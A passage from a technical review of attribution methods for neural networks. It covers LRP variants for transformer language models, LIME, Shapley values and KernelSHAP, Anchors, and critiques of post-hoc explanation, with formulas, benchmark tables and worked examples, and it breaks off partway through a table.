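Neither method needs its own machinery. Ali and colleagues showed that CP-LRP is equivalent to gradient times input with the attention weights and the normalization divisor "detached", an instruction that makes the software treat them as constants when it computes gradients. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, extended the trick to AttnLRP. They rewrite each product as

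z = 0.5 · (a · b) + [0.5 · (a · b)]detached

The value of z does not change, but only the first half passes a gradient back, so each factor gets half the relevance. The softmax rule needs no change because it is identical to gradient times input for that layer. Activation functions inside the feed-forward layers pass relevance on unchanged. On the models Arras and colleagues timed, this version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

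LRP for transformers is gradient times input with certain gradients blocked or halved, and it still takes little compute. Altering a 4,096-token prompt one token at a time takes 4,096 forward passes. Achtibat and colleagues' method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for a prompt of any length, if it saves memory by recomputing some activations instead of storing them.

LRP's weak point is its memory use, because its backward pass needs the activations of every layer. Perturbation uses only forward passes, which do not need to store them all. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte processors, perturbation could handle the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 with 4,096 tokens of text, but LRP ran out of memory.

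### AttnLRP's results

To measure faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues replaced token embeddings with zeros, once starting from the most relevant tokens and once from the least relevant. A good ranking makes the logit fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they used the area between the two logit curves as the score. They tested LLaMA 2-7b on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles and on classifying IMDB film reviews, with 4,000 samples.

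| Method | Wikipedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 9.79 | 1.61 |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.01 |

Gradient times input did barely better than chance, which shows how much the blocked and halved gradients matter. On Wikipedia, the method that performed closest to AttnLRP was attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, here weighted by their gradients. Rollout cannot give negative scores or explain neurons in the feed-forward layers, but it was only modestly worse than AttnLRP at identifying which tokens mattered in this test. One objection to the test is that a text with zeroed tokens is an off-distribution input.

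The researchers measured where the improvement over CP-LRP came from by swapping in AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time. On Wikipedia, the attention rules raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and the rules for the feed-forward layers raised it to 10.93. LLaMA 2's feed-forward layers are gated, meaning they multiply two activations together, and AttnLRP splits relevance between the two.

The effect was larger in Mixtral 8x7b, which also uses softmax to route each token to specialized sub-networks. Here the test was whether the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question. Accuracy rose from 0.50 with CP-LRP to 0.70 with the new attention rules, to 0.78 with the gating rule and to 0.96 with the routing rule. In Flan-T5-XL, where the researchers changed only the attention rules, it rose from 0.90 to 0.94. The comparison is partly unfair to CP-LRP,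 because Ali and colleagues had not discussed gates or routing, so the AttnLRP researchers had to choose CP-LRP's rules for both.

For images, the choice of attention rule made little difference. On a vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens, CP-LRP scored 6.06 and AttnLRP scored 6.19 when both used the gamma rule in their linear layers. With the epsilon rule in those layers, CP-LRP scored 2.53. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, scored 4.71 on the same model, but Achtibat and colleagues found that it took too much computation to run on the language models, so their results do not show how AttnLRP compares with SHAP on text.

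The choice of rule can also make little difference outside images. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) replaced AttnLRP with the constant-weights rule in part of a model of how cells respond to perturbations. The two methods' relevance rankings correlated at 0.999 within the same cell and 0.946 across all cells.

### A test with known answers

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on about 29,000 real sentences in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The target score was the difference between the logits of the two forms. Because the verb's subject should determine its form, they could test the methods without blanking out anything, by checking whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. Their version of LRP treats attention weights as constants, like CP-LRP. They also tested ALTI-Logit,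 a rival method that makes the same assumption but does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers.

| Model | AttnLRP | LRP, constant weights | ALTI-Logit | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.885 | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.377 | 0.241 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
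| GPT-2 XL | 0.779 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| BERT base | 0.775 | 0.688 | not tested | 0.292 | 0.080 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both methods that ignore how the attention weights are computed. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models consist of mostly similar components. Gated layers alone do not seem to explain it. Llama has them and GPT-2 does not, and AttnLRP gained from them in the earlier experiment, but AttnLRP also beat constant-weights LRP on BERT, which has none. On BERT base, even the size of the plain gradient matched AttnLRP's score of 0.775.

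The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb form relies on the subject to do so. The model might instead use another clue, such as "these" before a plural noun, and a faithful explanation would then score lower. Even allowing for this weakness, a user with a new model cannot tell from these results whether AttnLRP or a simpler method will explain it better.

### Relevance inside the network

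Achtibat and colleagues also used the relevance of individual neurons to find ones they could change. They gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and the model continued with "Arctic".

Ranking the neurons by relevance identified neuron 3948 in the feed-forward part of layer 17, which responds to text about low temperatures. When active, it adds a fixed vector to the token's running representation, and this vector raises the logits of words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". The same method identified a neuron for sweets from the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and". Switching off the first neuron and strongly amplifying the second changed the model's answer for where ice bears live to "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness changed it to "desert".

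These edits show that the neurons can influence the output in the expected direction. They are weaker evidence that the relevance scores are accurate, because a neuron that pushes the output toward candy will do so when amplified enough, whether or not LRP ranked it correctly. Switching off the cold neuron alone better tests its role in the original answer. However, a few chosen prompts cannot show how often the highest-ranked neurons matter most, or whether a simpler ranking would also have found them.

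Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, ran a more systematic test, using activation patching as the standard. Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. It measures a component's effect directly but needs a separate run for each component. A faster approximation, attribution patching, estimates the effect of component n as

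(n(patch) − n(original)) · ∂L/∂n

where L is the target score. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient with the coefficient by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. Both approximations need only two forward passes and one backward pass.

The researchers compared RelP with the gradient-based method on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a drink to", with names in place of the letters. The model should continue with A, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the two people. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the gradient-based estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, compared with 0.956 for RelP's estimates. RelP did better across all eight models. The gains were largest for the feed-forward layers and the running representation that each layer adds to, and smaller for attention outputs.

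This is some of the best evidence for LRP in language models, because it compares the scores with measured effects and the replacement activations come from ordinary sentences. However, the evidence is about components rather than input tokens, and the task is simple and repetitive. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also note that the models were small or medium-sized, each prompt had a known counterpart, and the target was always a single token, so the results may not carry over to free-form text.

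In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the small group of internal features that a 70-million-parameter model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. RelP found groups about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along its path for each explanation.

Other researchers have started to use internal relevance to study and improve models. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to find neurons that matter for particular languages in multilingual models. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends AttnLRP's product rule to the weights and uses the scores to guide further training. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses relevance to reduce false statements as a model generates text.

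### Relevance that belongs to position

Attention on its own does not account for word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP for transformers assigned no relevance to this information. In some models, the first layer receives the sum of a token's embedding and a position vector, and the earlier methods left out the position vector's share of the relevance. In three sizes of the image model DeiT, that share was between 9% and 22% of the total.

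For these models the fix is the epsilon rule applied to a sum of two terms, where z = P + E:

R(P) = P · R(z) / (P + E + ε)

The Llama models instead encode position by rotating the query and key vectors in each attention layer by angles that depend on the token's position. Because a rotation is a multiplication, Bakish and colleagues split its relevance equally between the vector and the rotation, as AttnLRP does for other products. They collect the rotation's share, the positional relevance, separately in every layer, then add its positive part to the positive part of the token's ordinary relevance.

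They tested the method by adding tokens to an empty input in order of relevance and by removing the least relevant ones. With LLaMA 2-7B on film reviews, the main score for adding tokens rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796, and an error measure fell by 14.5%. With LLaMA 3-8B, the main score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next token. On DeiT, the method was better than AttnLRP at identifying unimportant image patches, but worse in half the tests of identifying the most important ones.

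The gains are fairly consistent, but it is not clear that they come from restoring the missing relevance. Without the step that collects positive relevance separately in each layer, the LLaMA 2 score was 0.759, lower than AttnLRP's. That step also discards all evidence against the prediction, so the final scores no longer add up to the output. This loss of conservation was one of the main complaints about earlier methods. Positional relevance alone scored 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, above AttnLRP and almost level with the full method. It may carry much of the same information as ordinary relevance, since both flow back through the same attention layers. The test may also be unable to distinguish well between them.

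### Rules for operations instead of layers

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication so that researchers don't have to design a rule for every new kind of layer. Software that trains neural networks already records these operations to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same record backward.

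The record contains only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b is 1 with respect to both a and b, so the software stores neither, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the calculation. It leaves a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can reconstruct a and b. It then completes the postponed steps.

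DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models. These included language, image and speech models, as well as Mamba, which does not use attention. Lee and Millan Arias call the method model-agnostic because it needs no architecture-specific code, but it still needs the model's weights and activations, unlike LIME and SHAP.

The researchers tested faithfulness on only four of the models. For reading-comprehension questions, the highest-scoring token fell inside the correct answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score of 1.46 on a perturbation test and ran about 60% faster, but used more memory. The scores matched partly because the researchers had set DynamicLRP's rules to imitate AttnLRP's settings for images. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with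 1.69 for an established LRP program.

Covering an operation means only that DynamicLRP has some rule for it. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute size. In the loan example, this kind of split conserved relevance but counted an applicant's debts in their favor.

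## LIME and Shapley explainers: learning from altered inputs

Unlike LRP, LIME and SHAP need only a network's outputs for many altered copies of the input.

### The case for leaving the model closed

The most practical argument for model-agnostic methods is that they work without access to a model's internals. Companies offer many of the strongest language models only through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, so outsiders cannot run LRP on them. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a version of LIME that sends altered prompts to GPT-4o mini and scores each reply by its similarity to the original one. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids most of these calls by running the altered inputs through a smaller open model, but this helps only to the extent that the two models behave alike. Some companies also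 withhold the model's probabilities, which can make the scores rougher because, as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, an alteration then has a visible effect only if it changes the most likely token.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, make a wider case for keeping the explanation separate from the model. Developers can then use the most accurate model they have, even if nobody could understand it. They can replace it later without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and compare two models in the same terms. The explanation can also use features that people understand when the model's own features mean nothing to them. To illustrate this, the researchers explained how two very different classifiers judged the sentence "This is not bad." One was a linear model that counted words, and the other was an LSTM, a neural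 network that reads text in sequence, working from numerical sentence embeddings. Both explanations were short lists of words with weights.

Another argument for methods that use only inputs and outputs is theoretical. Apart from random variation in the sampling, they automatically satisfy implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. AttnLRP's scores, by contrast, can change when engineers write the same computation in a different form. Someone who has been refused a bank loan wants to know which facts about them mattered, and the internal structure of the bank's software is irrelevant to that.

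The case for model-agnostic explainers is strong when the question is about a network's behavior. It is weaker when a researcher wants to know how the network reached its output, because very different computations can produce the same outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a black box may be unacceptable where an exact explanation is legally or ethically required, and that user corrections are harder to build into a model whose inner workings are hidden.

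### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may behave simply near one input, much as a curve looks straight from close up. LIME fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near that input, and presents the surrogate's weights as the explanation. The usual version has five steps.

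1. Divide the input into interpretable features. For text these are the distinct words, and for images they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw random masks. A mask z′ has a 1 for every feature to keep and a 0 for every feature to remove. LIME deletes removed words and turns removed superpixels gray.
3. Run the model on each altered input z and record the target score f(z), usually the probability of a class.
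4. Give each altered input a weight according to its similarity to the original.
5. Fit a linear model g(z′) that predicts the recorded scores from the masks, using only a few features.

The weight in step 4 comes from a proximity kernel,

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance between the original input x and the altered one, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Steps 4 and 5 together solve one optimization problem, which is to find the surrogate g that minimizes

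L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

L measures how poorly the surrogate matches the model on the altered inputs, with nearby ones counting most. Ω measures the surrogate's complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity if more than K features have a nonzero weight, so the user sets the explanation's maximum length in advance. A larger K lets the surrogate match the model more closely but makes the explanation harder to read. An exact solution would take too long, so LIME first picks K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

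How long an explanation takes depends on the number of model runs. With 5,000 masks, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

One advantage of fitting a surrogate is that the software can use L to detect a poor fit and warn the user. But a surrogate cannot explain a label if its features don't capture what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", graying out superpixels cannot explain the label, because every superpixel has the tint. The altered inputs can also be unnatural. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a language model fill the gaps.

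Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that under LIME's default settings for text, the scores converge to fixed values as the number of masks grows. When the model is linear, a word's score is close to the model's coefficient for the word times the word's value in the document. When the model is a simple decision tree, the words that decide the outcome get large scores. LIME therefore gives sensible answers in these cases, where the right answer is known, but at the default kernel width the proof requires an astronomically large number of masks. Mardaoui and Garreau also know of no principled way to choose the width, and in one of their examples a word's score changed from negative to positive as the width grew.

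### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley was working on a different problem in 1953, namely how to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes his solution as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To explain a model, researchers treat the features as players. A coalition S is a set of features to keep, and its worth v(S) is the target score when only those features remain. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

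φi = Σ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The formula is easier to understand as an average over orderings. Start with no features and add them one at a time in random order. The bracket is the change in the output when feature i arrives, and the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S arrived before it.

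When removed inputs are set to zero, the two-input network from the first section outputs 0 with neither input, 0 with x1 alone, 2 with x2 alone and 3 with both. If x1 is added first, it contributes 0 and x2 then contributes 3. If x2 is added first, it contributes 2 and x1 then contributes 1. Averaged over both orders, x1 contributes 0.5 and x2 contributes 2.5.

What sets this average apart is that it is the only way of scoring that satisfies four axioms:

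- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, because its version of efficiency already covers dummies. The small network shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Its output is the sum of two simpler games, one that has value 2 whenever x2 is present and one that has value 1 only when both inputs are. In the first game, x1 is a dummy, so x2 gets the full 2. In the second, the inputs are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 0.5. By linearity, the results add up to (0.5, 2.5), as before. Sarpong and Commey outline the general proof, which breaks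 down any game in this way.

Conservation, the central requirement of LRP, allows many different explanations, so axioms that allow exactly one are an advantage. But the axioms guarantee less than they seem to, because they don't specify v. Someone still has to decide what the model's output is when a feature is "absent". The usual choices are to replace the feature with a fixed value, to average over values taken from other data, or to average only over values that fit with the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the last two agree only when the features are statistically independent. The symmetry axiom is also more natural for its original purpose of fair division. Two partners who can earn nothing without each other have a fair claim to half the profit each, but that is a judgment about fairness, not a fact about a network that an explanation could discover.

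### From LIME to KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected Shapley values with LIME. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME and LRP, all produce an explanation of the form

g(z′) = φ0 + φ1·z′1 + … + φM·z′M,

where M is the number of features. They then proved that only one choice of scores has three properties. Local accuracy means that g equals the model's output at the actual input. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall. The scores that satisfy all three are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee called them SHAP values, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and defined v as the model's expected output given the features that remain.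 Because this expectation is hard to compute, practical versions usually treat the features as independent.

LIME's kernel was a heuristic choice, and its scores generally lack at least one of the three properties. Lundberg and Lee asked which kernel would make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. The answer was to drop the complexity penalty Ω and give a mask that keeps k of the M features the weight

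π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of different masks that keep k features. This method is KernelSHAP. For the masks that keep everything or nothing the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. With four features, a mask that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a mask that keeps two has 0.125. A nearly empty mask shows what a feature does alone, a nearly full one shows what it adds to the rest, and the Shapley value needs both. LIME's kernel favors only the nearly full ones.

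*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits KernelSHAP's regression to Charnes and colleagues in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they found this econometric work while preparing their own. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general scheme in which a simple function approximates the model over a chosen set of altered inputs. In this scheme, LIME and KernelSHAP differ mainly in which altered inputs they weight most heavily.

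Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2^d coalitions of d features, about a million for 20 features, so KernelSHAP fits its regression to a random sample of them. When Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, it reached accurate estimates with fewer model runs than averaging over random orderings did. *PolySHAP* (2026) improves the estimates by adding terms to the regression for combinations of features and converting the result back to ordinary Shapley values. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates that each explanation of a language model's output takes a few hundred calls or more. Users can reduce the number of calls by switching whole sentences on and off instead of single tokens, but the scores are then coarser.

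### What one missing mask changes

The small network has only four masks, so we can fit the surrogate to all of them and see exactly what the weights do. The simplest fit counts all four equally. KernelSHAP matches the full and empty masks exactly and gives the other two a weight of 0.5 each. LIME's default kernel for text, in the form that Mardaoui and Garreau give, depends only on the share t of words removed:

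weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 · 0.25²)).

If we treat the two inputs as words, the unaltered pair has a weight of 1, each pair with one word masked has a weight of about 0.50, and the pair with both masked has a weight of about 0.0003, so the last barely affects the fit. The table lists each surrogate's predictions when the fit uses every mask once.

| Inputs kept | Network | Equal weights | KernelSHAP | LIME's text kernel |
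|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 3 | 3.00 |
| x1 only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| x2 only | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.00 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Scores (x1, x2) | | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | (1, 3) |

With equal weights, the regression returns the Shapley values, although it misses every output by 0.25. With LIME's kernel, the surrogate is nearly perfect on the three heavily weighted masks and off by 1 on the fourth. Its scores equal the leave-one-out scores because leave-one-out uses the same three masks. In a real run, the result also depends on the sampler, because masks drawn more often have more influence on the fit.

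None of the surrogates matches all four outputs, and no linear surrogate could. Writing z1 and z2 for whether each input is present, the network's output is

y = 2·z2 + 1·z1·z2.

The last term is an interaction, which an additive explanation can only include in the scores of x1 and x2. Shapley values give each input half of the interaction's one point, while leave-one-out gives the full point to each. Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule, which both returned (0, 3), in effect give all of it to x2. All these methods give x2 the 2 points it contributes alone and differ only in how they assign the interaction.

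With more than two features, equal weights no longer generally give Shapley values. If a model outputs 1 only when three features are all present, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, but an equally weighted fit gives each 1/4, so the scores add up to 3/4 instead of the output of 1. These scores are Banzhaf values, an alternative from game theory that counts every coalition of features equally.

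A different choice of weights can even reverse the sign. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1, the average of the 5 points it adds when counted first and the 3 it subtracts when counted second. The leave-one-out score of each is −3, and so is its weight in a LIME fit that ignores the fully masked input. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. Lundberg and Lee take this as support for SHAP, because they hold that a good explanation should match the explanations of people who understand the model. But the participants were dividing credit, which is the problem Shapley values were designed for. A doctor who wants to know how the score will change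 once the fever passes needs the leave-one-out score, which shows that removing the fever raises the sickness score by 3.

An explainer can report the interaction separately. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index, which scores groups of features as well as single ones. For the small network, it gives 0 to x1, 2 to x2 and 1 to the pair, so no information is lost. But the explanation can become long, because a text with 50 distinct words has 1,225 pairs.

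### Testing LIME on models and people

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on sparse linear classifiers and decision trees, which were simple enough that the words they used were known. They trained these models to judge reviews of books and DVDs, using at most ten words for any one review. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of the words that the models used. Another procedure, which removed the most influential words one by one until the prediction changed, did much worse on the decision trees because removing a single word often had no effect. This is good evidence that LIME can find the words a model uses, but large neural networks are harder to test in this way because nobody knows which words they use.

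The researchers then examined a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words by hand, was 88.6% accurate on the held-out messages and 69.0% accurate on the web pages.

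Online workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, even though the other classifier was more accurate on the held-out messages. They did better with LIME than with the simpler word-removal procedure, but they did well with both, so part of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable explanation. They also did considerably better when the software chose varied examples that covered many important words than when it chose examples at random.

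Other workers tried to repair the worse classifier. They read ten explanations and marked words to delete. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words and passed it to new workers. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of work in total, the classifiers were considerably more accurate on the web pages, which the workers did not know existed.

For the last experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier had misclassified one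 husky on snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without an explanation or saw another kind of explanation, so it cannot show how much of the change was due to LIME. The two mistakes already suggested that snow was the cause, and 12 students had thought of it unaided. The researchers had also planted the fault, so they knew that the highlighted snow was the cause, which users of an unfamiliar model would not know.

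### Rules instead of scores

If a linear surrogate cannot express an interaction, one solution is to use a different kind of surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 14 variants of LIME, most of which keep the linear form. Its new variant uses a decision tree with gradual instead of abrupt splits, and it imitated models of tabular data more closely than the usual surrogates did.

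Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, later proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule instead of scores (*Anchors*, 2018). For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the classifier almost always predicts a positive review. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in this sentence, so a reader might wrongly expect the word to be positive in "not good" as well. The rule does not imply this, because it applies only when both "not" and "bad" are present.

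Formally, a rule A is an anchor if

P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z) ≥ 0.95,

where z is a randomly altered input and f now returns the predicted class. This probability is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the share of altered inputs to which it applies. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the most precise candidates at each stage and tests more altered inputs where it can't yet tell which candidates are best. Among the rules that are precise enough, it returns the one with the widest coverage.

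Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME by asking 26 students to predict what a model would do in new cases, allowing "I don't know" as an answer. After one explanation of a model that predicts income, students who saw an anchor answered 43.1% of the cases and got all of those right. Students who saw a LIME explanation answered 89.2% and got 68.3% of those right, so they made more correct predictions overall (roughly 61% of all cases) but also many more mistakes. After a second explanation, precision (the share of answers that were right) was about equal on this task, at 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend, precision was slightly lower with anchors than with LIME after one explanation but much higher after two, at 95.8% against 72.9%. Anchors are therefore most useful where a wrong prediction is worse than no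 prediction.

Anchors are least useful near a model's decision boundary, where almost any alteration changes the output. For one man whom the income model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and marital status. It was accurate but applied to hardly anyone else, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a LIME explanation may be more informative in such a case.

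## The case against explaining a model after the fact

Every method described so far explains a model after the fact. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is a mistake for decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis, and that people should use models they can read directly. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere, and the user usually can't tell where. If 90% of explanations are correct, a judge reading one doesn't know whether it is among the 10% that are wrong.

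Matching the model's outputs is not enough either, because an explanation can match them using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that it depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model cannot fit a curved effect of age, so it may use race to compensate. The same can happen with LIME's linear surrogates. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

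Cynthia Rudin objects that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. She prints two attention maps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. LRP can do better, because its signed scores separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. But even a correct score for a patch of fur does not show whether the network responded to its color, texture or outline.

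### Wrong somewhere, but where?

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) turns the first argument into a theorem. It measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity) and proves that any simpler explanation has some error. This is hard to dispute, but the error may lie far from the input the user cares about. For example, the two-input network from the first section reduces to 3·x2 around the input (2, 1). This simpler formula is exact there, but at (0, 1) it gives 3 where the network gives 2. A user who knows where the formula holds can rely on it there, so the real danger is using an explanation without knowing where it fails.

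Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin by pointing out that scientists routinely use idealizations, deliberate distortions of the truth. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, argues that explanations can serve as idealized representations of a black box "when things go well". A physicist who ignores friction knows what the calculation leaves out and can check whether it matters. Someone who reads a heatmap often doesn't know what it leaves out or whether the omission matters, so the comparison with science supports only explanations that someone has tested.

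### Replacing the model

Rudin's alternative is to train a model that needs no separate explanation. One of her examples is a list of three rules that a learning algorithm found. The list predicts an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of the entries on COMPAS surveys, more than half of the surveys will contain an error.

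A readable model can also end up more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting errors in the data.

Rudin's argument is strong for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, and she mostly limits her claim about accuracy to such data. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. No interpretable model comes close to today's language models at writing, programming or answering open-ended questions. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. The ban would still allow language models for tasks that only they can do. It would stop a bank from using one to decide on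 loans if a short list of rules did as well, and in that case replacing the model is clearly better than explaining it.

Rudin also concedes that explanations can expose faults. She describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's condition. In her view, an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. LRP revealed a similar problem with the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

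### The same score for opposite behavior

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some questions, many attribution methods come with no guarantee that their scores will be right often enough to be useful. These questions ask how the output would respond if a feature changed near its current value. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

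The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over a baseline:

Σj φj = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φj is the score of feature j, and X comes from the baseline, which can be a single reference input or a whole dataset. A method is linear if features that don't interact can't affect each other's scores. In other words, if

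f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp),

then feature j gets the score that the method would give it for fj alone. SHAP, in its usual version that fills in missing features independently of the others, and integrated gradients have both properties.

Three simple functions of a single input illustrate the idea of the proof. The actual input is 2 and the baseline is 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be f(2) − f(0).

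| | Function | f(0) | f(2) | Slope at 2 | Score |
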